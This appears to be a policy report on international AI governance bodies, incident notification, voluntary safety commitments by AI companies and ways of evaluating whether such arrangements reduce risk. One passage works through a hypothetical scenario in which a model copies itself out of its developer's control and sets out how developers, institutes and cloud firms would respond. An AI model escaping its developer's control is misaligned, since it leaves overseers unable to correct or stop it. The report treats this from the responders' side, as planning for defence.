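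In July 2026 members met in Seoul as the network completed its first guidance on good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. But the network lacks members with authority. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the British institute, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, can't compel a company to hand over a model. The FSB differs in this respect, because its central banks can examine a bank's accounts without the bank's permission.

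The EU's AI Office does have that authority within the EU, and an independent panel of scientists can formally alert it when they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They see problems before anyone else does, but outsiders can't check what they leave out.

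The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership but the least agreement to build on. Delegations from 163 countries attended in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the previous co-chairs' conclusion that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

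China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the only one of these bodies with its own treaty, which 29 countries signed in July. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the organisation had 38 founding members and would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was mostly for show, with no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members looks wrong, since Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African countries among the first 29. The participants' criticism that the organisation had offered no clear commitments is better supported.

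President Trump announced the US body on 4 October. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton serves on it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Its main task is to keep America ahead in AI. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what powers it would have. Because the body reports directly to the president, it may not need many formal powers to get federal agencies to cooperate.

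### Notification within hours

A body with members, staff and a mandate can still be useless in an emergency if nobody has decided who calls whom. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) writes that one of the most consequential open questions is what happens after the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk.

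The most detailed example comes from public health. The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind 196 countries. A government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also follow up on rumours, and the government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours, though it faces no penalty if it doesn't.

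These rules worked badly during COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website, not from the Chinese government. It asked for details the next day and got a reply on 3 January, after the deadline. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again.

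The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events in 2021, concluded that the declaration could have come by 22 January. It was at least as critical of what followed. Although the declaration was the highest alert the regulations then allowed, most governments spent February waiting to see what would happen. The United States and Britain, which the 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked first and second in the world for preparedness, were among the countries that did badly.

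Prompt reporting can also harm whoever reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Similarly, if an AI developer reports a dangerous flaw, regulators might suspend its model while a rival that stays silent about the same flaw keeps its customers. A notification rule for AI should therefore limit what other governments may do to whoever reports first, or at least require them to check rival models for the same problem.

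The health rules did improve after these failures. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but the United States rejected them.

### A shared scale

People who have never worked together also need a shared definition of "serious". The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a common scale for nuclear events in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An event that hurt nobody can still reach level 3 if enough of the plant's safeguards failed. Counting failed safeguards this way would be worth copying for AI, where so many known incidents are near misses.

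Governments rate their own nuclear events, and first ratings can be far too low. Japan rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 six days later and to 7 after a month. The International Atomic Energy Agency intends its event scale for explaining events to the public, not for deciding how to respond. An AI scale would have the same limits and be harder to define, because there is no unit for measuring loss of control over a model as there is for radiation dose.

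### A registry of if-then plans

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers have planned far more for preventing failures than for responding to them together. The large developers have internal triggers, such as a test score that requires stronger safeguards. But no developer, cloud firm or government knows what the others would do once a trigger fired, so their first discussions about how to respond would take place during a crisis.

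Under the proposal, a public authority would run a registry of plans. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud firms, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and suggest changes. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed confidential. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond, which it would forfeit if the conditions for action in its plan were met and it failed to act.

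In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The paper doesn't work through this scenario, so suppose four organisations have filed the following plans.

| Who files | If | Then | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff suspect that a copy is running elsewhere | Confirm it and tell the AI safety institute | 24 hours |
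| AI safety institute | A developer confirms an escape | Test the same model and rate the danger | 72 hours |
| Cybersecurity agency | The institute rates the danger as serious | Ask the cloud firm to suspend the accounts involved | 24 hours |
| Cloud firm | An agency asks in writing | Suspend the accounts and preserve the evidence | 12 hours |

Each plan looks reasonable, but each step waits for the one before, so together they take 132 hours. Meanwhile, the copy can keep running and perhaps move elsewhere. A reviewer who saw all four plans could suggest that the cloud firm suspend the accounts provisionally as soon as the developer confirms the escape. That would cut the delay to 36 hours, and the institute could run its tests while the accounts are frozen. The cloud firm would probably want something in return, such as a promise from the developer to compensate any customer whose account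 the firm suspends by mistake.

The comparison could also expose a clash between the developer's plans and its users' plans. Say the developer plans to switch off the public version of the model while its engineers look for the flaw, but a hundred banks have filed plans that assume three days' notice of any withdrawal. The response to the escape would then cause a failure across the banking sector. The developer might instead keep a restricted version running for critical users, or the banks might have to practise switching away from the model faster. It's much better to argue about these options before an incident.

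If the model escaped, everyone else's deadlines would start when the developer gave notice. Afterwards the registry's staff could compare what each organisation did with what it had filed, decide whether anyone should lose a bond, and rewrite the scenario.

Mengesha suggests that openness about plans, without legal commitments, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That seems right for the cloud firm, which has nothing to gain from waiting and only needs to know whom to believe. It is more doubtful where acting requires a sacrifice. The paper cites Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments in support, but the students in those experiments also announced their plans, and the groups facing an uncertain threshold still failed. In such cases, the bonds would matter more than the filing. But bonds require someone with the authority to keep the money, so a registry that uses them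 starts to resemble a regulator.

The paper describes other ways the scheme could fail. Companies may file plans they can't or won't carry out, the scenarios may miss what actually happens, and everyone may mistake having plans on file for being ready. The 2019 preparedness rankings are a good reason to take that last danger seriously. Regular exercises are the obvious check. Mengesha's minimum version of the scheme, which a single country could start with, includes them along with a set of scenarios, some willing participants and a body to review the plans.

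### Whether so many bodies help or hurt

Some duplication already exists. In the United States, a centre within the standards agency NIST has agreements to test models from five developers before release. The executive order of June 2026 created a separate route for early access, led by the Treasury and two security agencies. Tanner and colleagues could not establish whether the two would connect. The October task force now oversees both. Internationally, the network of institutes works on shared testing methods without China, and in July a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues for linking the existing institutes through common reporting standards and shared methods instead of founding more organisations.

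Duplication mostly wastes money and officials' time. A more serious criticism is that a choice of forums lets companies and governments pick the weakest. In March 2007, for example, Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, switched its regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide had to sell itself to a rival, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

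*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, offers better evidence than a single case. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so the study could compare how they treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, so a bank free to choose its examiner would clearly prefer a state one. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often.

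The rotation also suggests a remedy, because a bank that sees both examiners in turn can't avoid the stricter one. AI developers can mostly choose who examines them. Nothing would have stopped Anthropic from seeking an easier examiner when it decided not to submit its latest model to a British institute, though the decision doesn't show that it wanted one. The network could agree on which of its institutes will test each major model, and publicly name any developer that refuses.

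Governments can also choose between forums to avoid duties, though that isn't always why they join two. Kazakhstan signed the agreement on China's new organisation (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026) less than a month after joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. It may simply want technology from both sides. Some specialists in the July discussion feared that the two groups would harden the division between Washington and Beijing. Countries that belong to both make that a little less likely.

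Defenders of overlap see it as protection against one institution failing. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can make it more reliable, as a second engine does for an aircraft. Suppose two bodies each have an 80% chance of spotting a danger. If they work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 96%. But suppose that in 15% of cases the developer withholds evidence that both bodies need. Each can still have an 80% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 85%, so the second body adds five percentage points instead of 16. A new forum therefore adds little if it reads the same company reports as the old ones, and much more if it has its own source of evidence, such as hospital data or confidential reports from engineers.

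Overlap has already helped once. When the United States sat out the third joint test, the other nine members still ran it. A single organisation that depended on American staff and money might have stopped. But overlap can't replace powers that only the absent country has. Institutes elsewhere can't make an American developer give them access to an unreleased model if the US government doesn't want it to.

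The United States and China, the two powers that matter most, are talking outside all these bodies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the two began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. The specialists whom Tanner and colleagues brought together thought that UN talks would produce little unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as reporting systemic risk in the financial sector. Both countries belong to the FSB, whose members already supervise banks and have begun to track how much those banks depend on the same AI suppliers. A first registry could start there with a single scenario, the sudden loss of a model that many banks use. It would not cover hospitals at first, but it would not require a new organisation.

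## Making voluntary commitments change behaviour

A registry of emergency plans is useful only if the companies that file them follow them, and companies are mostly free to break their promises about AI safety. Other industries have relied on voluntary commitments for decades, with results ranging from large safety gains to slightly worse pollution. Much of the difference depended on who checked compliance and what happened to firms that fell short.

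### When a promise is worth keeping

A commitment needs five things to have much effect: a specific act, a deadline, a way to check, a checker other than the company that made the promise, and a consequence for breaking it. "We will put safety first" has none of them. A company could instead promise that an AI safety institute will test whether the company's newest model can help people make biological weapons, and will publish the result by 31 March so that anyone can tell whether the promise was kept. The company could also agree that public agencies may cancel their contracts with it if the test doesn't happen by then.

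A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking it

Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a promised test, and there is a 20% chance that it would be caught and penalised. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.20 = $50 million. If the chance were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, and if it were 2%, $500 million. The chance depends on both discovery and punishment, so if outsiders notice 40% of breaches and act on half of those, it is 20%.

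Courts don't have to impose the whole penalty. A $5 million fine, $10 million in higher insurance premiums and $40 million in profits lost when customers leave add up to $55 million, which is just enough.

Fines alone look weak compared with what companies could gain from a breach in frontier AI. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the fine would deter only breaches worth less than €240 million. If releasing a model a few months early were worth €1.5 billion, the fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. An order to withdraw the model might deter it, because it would take away the gain.

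The condition is too pessimistic about some companies, since many people also keep promises because they believe in them. But where safety depends on the least careful developer, a commitment has to change the behaviour of a company that would rather not keep it.

### Chemical firms that graded themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of management practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Through most of the 1990s members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no company for falling short.

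Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that plants had to report by law. They measured each plant against the emissions they estimated were normal for its size and type, then compared members with non-members. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly.

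Dirtier firms may have had harder problems to solve. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar ones outside the programme. They still found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%, but in a companion study they found that it cut accidents by about two-thirds.

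The two results are fairly consistent. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, so managers have strong reasons to use good advice on preventing one. Extra emissions within the legal limit cost the company very little. This suggests that pledges are unlikely to deal with slow systemic risks from AI. A gradual loss of clinical skill is more like the emissions than the explosion, because the software company that contributes to it loses almost nothing.

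### Nuclear operators that inspected each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led American utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year. Its inspection teams include experts from other power companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that they review every American reactor about every two years, and that some 13,000 experts have taken part. Chief executives hear the criticism in person and learn how INPO's ratings of their plants compare with everyone else's.

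*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) gives the fullest account of how this worked, drawing on interviews and internal documents. Utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in how the others operated. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document makes the same point and notes that the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members for change.

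Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of the management, and senior executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's backing.

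Insurance added to the pressure. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that federal law made the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. The difficulty of getting cover probably mattered more than the shared liability, because in 1979 each reactor owed at most $5 million towards another's accident. That was a minor worry compared with the possibility that the whole industry might close.

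Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO can't claim all of that improvement, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. INPO's Jeff Place gives utility staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors noticed that acid was eating into the steel reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found a large hole in it in 2002.

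Even so, the nuclear programme had most of what Responsible Care lacked. Outsiders inspected the plants, executives could lose their jobs over a bad result, and a regulator could close the plant. Under Responsible Care, the chance of detection and the penalty were both close to zero. Most utilities also held local monopolies, which no programme could create, so they could admit an embarrassing fault without losing customers to a rival, while chemical firms had to compete with one another.

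Several nuclear startups are balking at joining the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). A startup that stays out avoids INPO's inspections but still benefits from the industry's safety record.

The oil industry had a chance to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. The co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill said the commission might recommend a similar body in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). In 2011 the industry created a safety centre inside its main lobbying organisation, although the commission had warned that lobbying made that organisation a poor choice for the job.

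Frontier AI has features of both industries. There are only a few developers, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all, as in nuclear power. But developers compete for the same customers, as chemical firms do, and no American regulator can close a data centre the way the NRC can close a reactor.

### Public lists that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other countries assess each country's laws and practices, and FATF, which has no power to fine a country, publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses. A listed country normally agrees to a plan with deadlines, and comes off the list when FATF is satisfied. FATF has listed more than 100 countries and territories, and more than 80 have made enough changes to be removed.

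Many of these countries might have changed their laws anyway. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) examines the effect of the list itself from 2010 to 2015. Countries generally became candidates for listing if they did badly on at least ten of FATF's 16 most important recommendations, so Morse could account for how weak their laws had been beforehand. Listed countries criminalised terrorist financing to FATF's standard sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Morse attributes this largely to international banks, which moved business away from listed countries.

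*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

A country can pass a law without catching many criminals, though. FATF's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, but nearly all did poorly or only moderately at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. Powerful countries also have less to fear. In 2016, FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for letting people hide behind anonymous companies, but it has never put the country on the list.

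A public list of AI developers that refuse an independent test could work in the same way, if hospitals, banks and public agencies required the test in their contracts. Competition would help because buyers could threaten to move to a rival, but the threat fails if every leading developer refuses. Buyers also need a reason to check the list. Banks respond to FATF partly because their own regulators punish them for handling dirty money, so the market penalty depends partly on law. A hospital would be more likely to check an AI list if its insurer or regulator asked which models it used.

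### What companies did about their 2023 promises

AI companies made their first large set of promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them signed commitments at the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what the models could do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

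Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

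Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those eleven hardly develop models, so the promise made little sense for them. Others may have had good security but not disclosed it, since describing defences in detail can help thieves. Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as failure, so their scores measure what outsiders could confirm, which may be less than what the companies did.

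The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have put pressure on them, but large developers also publish more and have larger safety teams.

Some of the wording was poor from the start. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so, read literally, it did not cover a company's best model if that model was slightly behind the leader's. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as proof of completion, assign duties to the companies they suit, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

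### The US accord and its auditors

The companies made their next large promise to the White House on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

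The arrangement is sensible and much clearer about checking than the 2023 promises were, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that companies had already taken or promised some of the same steps. That will make it hard to tell what the accord itself achieved.

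The September text had no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and one leader began building a reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning, and nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

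The commitments gained deadlines on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also meet by then to review compliance, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies "will aim" to do this. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit produced no findings for another year.

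Auditors have complained about the lack of rules for their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from firms that sell audits and would gain from stricter requirements.

An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more honestly when they don't depend on the companies they audit for work and when others check their measurements. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The researchers randomly chose some factories for a different system, in which they assigned the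 auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI model is under control, so a dishonest or timid auditor could more easily be lenient with an AI company. The task force could copy the Gujarat system without new legislation if the companies agreed. The companies would pay into a common fund, and an AI safety institute would assign auditors from an approved list and repeat a sample of their tests.

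Companies that break the accord might also face one penalty that its text doesn't provide for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. A company that falsely said it had hired an independent auditor could face a case. The FTC would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust".

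### Promises made in Paris, to the G7 and under EU law

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers more than the US accord. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Signatories agree to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments commit to safe channels for whistleblowers.

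The shutdown promise is specific enough to test, because an evaluator could ask a company to switch a model off and time how long it takes. Most of the other promises leave companies a way out. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Call sets no deadlines, and part of the signatories' promise on incident reporting is to explore whether a new mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth.

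Accounts differ even on who signed the Call. The Dutch government names nine states and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which relies on a Canadian statement, lists six states, ten companies and four non-profit groups. The Call is open to new members, which may explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies on either list that also signed the US accord, so Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have made none of the Paris promises.

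The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework is less demanding. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Publishing the answers makes companies easier to compare, and an answer that turns out to be false could embarrass the company that gave it. Even after the May 2026 update, the G7 cannot penalise a company for a poor answer or for not answering.

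Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code gives them an accepted way to show that they have done so. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework, review it every year and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They also agree to outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

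This resembles the nuclear arrangement, with a regulator behind the voluntary programme. But the code lets developers set many of their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and companies don't yet know how readily the understaffed AI Office will use its new power to fine them.

Each commitment scores two points for fully meeting a test, one for partly meeting it and none for failing it. The table includes the three older programmes for comparison.

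| Commitment | Specific act | Date | Way to check | Separate checker | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| INPO reviews | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| FATF lists | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| US accord, with the December dates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
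| Paris Call | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| EU Code of Practice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

These scores are judgements about design, and another reader could score most of them a point higher or lower. The accord's single point for consequences is the most generous, since it rests on a possible FTC case and the government's influence as a customer. Adding the points also makes the weaker commitments look better than they are. The condition for keeping a promise multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty, so if either is zero, a company has no financial reason to comply, however precise the promise is.

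### Why start with a pledge

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point first to their speed. The accord's signatories went from a two-page text to agreed deadlines in about nine weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, and in that time several generations of capable models appeared and became obsolete.

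Pledges also let companies try different methods before a legislature fixes one in law. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 commitments, accept this advantage and add that voluntary measures can apply across countries with different legal systems. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. If six companies each hire an auditor and publish what the audit involved, legislators will have six examples to choose from.

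Some pledges have already served as models for law. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework, and the EU's code asks for something similar. The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, instead welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

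### How pledges delay laws

A pledge can also reduce demand for the law it is supposed to lead to. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, telling some participants that companies had adopted a voluntary environmental programme. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

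The accord fits this pattern closely. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The signing came nine days after the poll closed and five weeks before the midterm elections. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Congress might not have passed a law without the accord, since the administration already opposed one. If the choice was between the accord and nothing, the accord is better.

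The other main objection is that companies will comply selectively, as the 2023 scores illustrate. Publishing a paper on a model's limits brings a company some credit, while protecting model weights is expensive and mostly invisible to outsiders. A company under pressure will naturally keep the less expensive promises first. Observers who look only at the overall score may then think the company is doing reasonably well, even if it has neglected the promise that matters most for safety.

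The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it, as INPO had. A self-regulatory organisation could provide this, and Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set one up. Clayton knows the model because he led the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The commission supervises an industry-funded body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so a firm can't avoid the rules by leaving. An AI version with optional membership would lose the developers it most needed, as INPO may now be losing the startups.

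Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory, but the task force can add a modest consequence on its own. Its 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the accord's current deadlines. The task force could publish a table showing which companies had hired an auditor, who the auditor was, what the auditor could examine and whether the board committee had met. Federal agencies could consult it before buying anything.

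## Judging whether the arrangement reduces risk

Few attempts to govern AI measure whether AI has become safer. A table of which companies have hired auditors, for example, would show only that the companies had done something. The United Nations panel counted over 40 types of instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that they rarely measure their real-world effect. Some have no way of measuring anything, and others measure only inputs, such as money or staff. UN News' *AI explained* describes these as "more than 40" frameworks, but one type can include hundreds of separate schemes, so the number of unevaluated schemes is probably much larger. The panel calls the current evidence on how well governance instruments work thin, and plans a brief on the subject.

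### Outputs, behaviour and harm

Outputs are what an arrangement itself produces, such as reports, meetings and warnings. Changes in behaviour are what companies, hospitals or governments do differently as a result. The arrangement's purpose is to reduce harm, and it can produce many outputs without doing so.

Suppose a group of health agencies wants to stop clinicians losing skills to AI. In two years it holds twelve meetings and publishes a guide, and 90 of the country's 100 hospitals adopt a policy based on it. Only 30 of them make clinicians practise reading scans without software, and most of those require just an hour a year. Clinicians' unaided scores keep falling. An annual report that listed only the meetings and the 90 policies would be accurate, but it would make a failed programme look like a success. Real institutions have had similar results. For example, governments largely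 followed the European board's warnings about housing, but the risks stayed high.

Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the arrangement. If the scores had risen, better medical training might have been the cause. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the arrangement.

### Ways to find out whether it worked

A before-and-after comparison with a control group is the most familiar method. Say one country requires clinicians to read some scans without AI every week, and the share of tumours they find unaided falls from 80% to 77% over two years. On its own, that looks like failure. But in a neighbouring country without the rule, the share falls from 81% to 73%. The estimated effect is

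(77 − 80) − (73 − 81) = −3 + 8 = 5 percentage points

The rule seems to have prevented more than half of the loss. This calculation needs the same measurement in both countries, starting before the rule, and good reason to think that their scores would have moved in parallel without it. It also needs a control group that the rule did not affect. Such a group is hard to find for rules on frontier developers, because a company that makes a model safer to satisfy European law may sell the same model in America. American users would then benefit too, and the comparison would show no effect.

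Evaluators can also use staggered adoption, in which different places start at different times. A health service could introduce the practice rule in ten regions a year and compare the regions that had started with those still waiting. Drawing lots for the order would prevent the early regions from being just the richest or most eager ones. Regions that started earlier are a poor control group for later ones, because the rule may still be changing their scores. Staggered adoption suits rules for hospitals, banks and schools because there are many of them. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York also start at different times, but they cover many of the same few developers, so the method suits them badly.

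Process tracing follows a single case step by step. If a bank stopped using a faulty model the day after a shared warning, the timing suggests the warning worked, but the bank may have noticed the fault itself. An email in which its engineers gave the warning as their reason would be much stronger evidence. The method requires dated records, access to the people involved and a serious search for other explanations. It can work with only one case, which makes it useful for frontier AI, but it can't measure how often warnings work.

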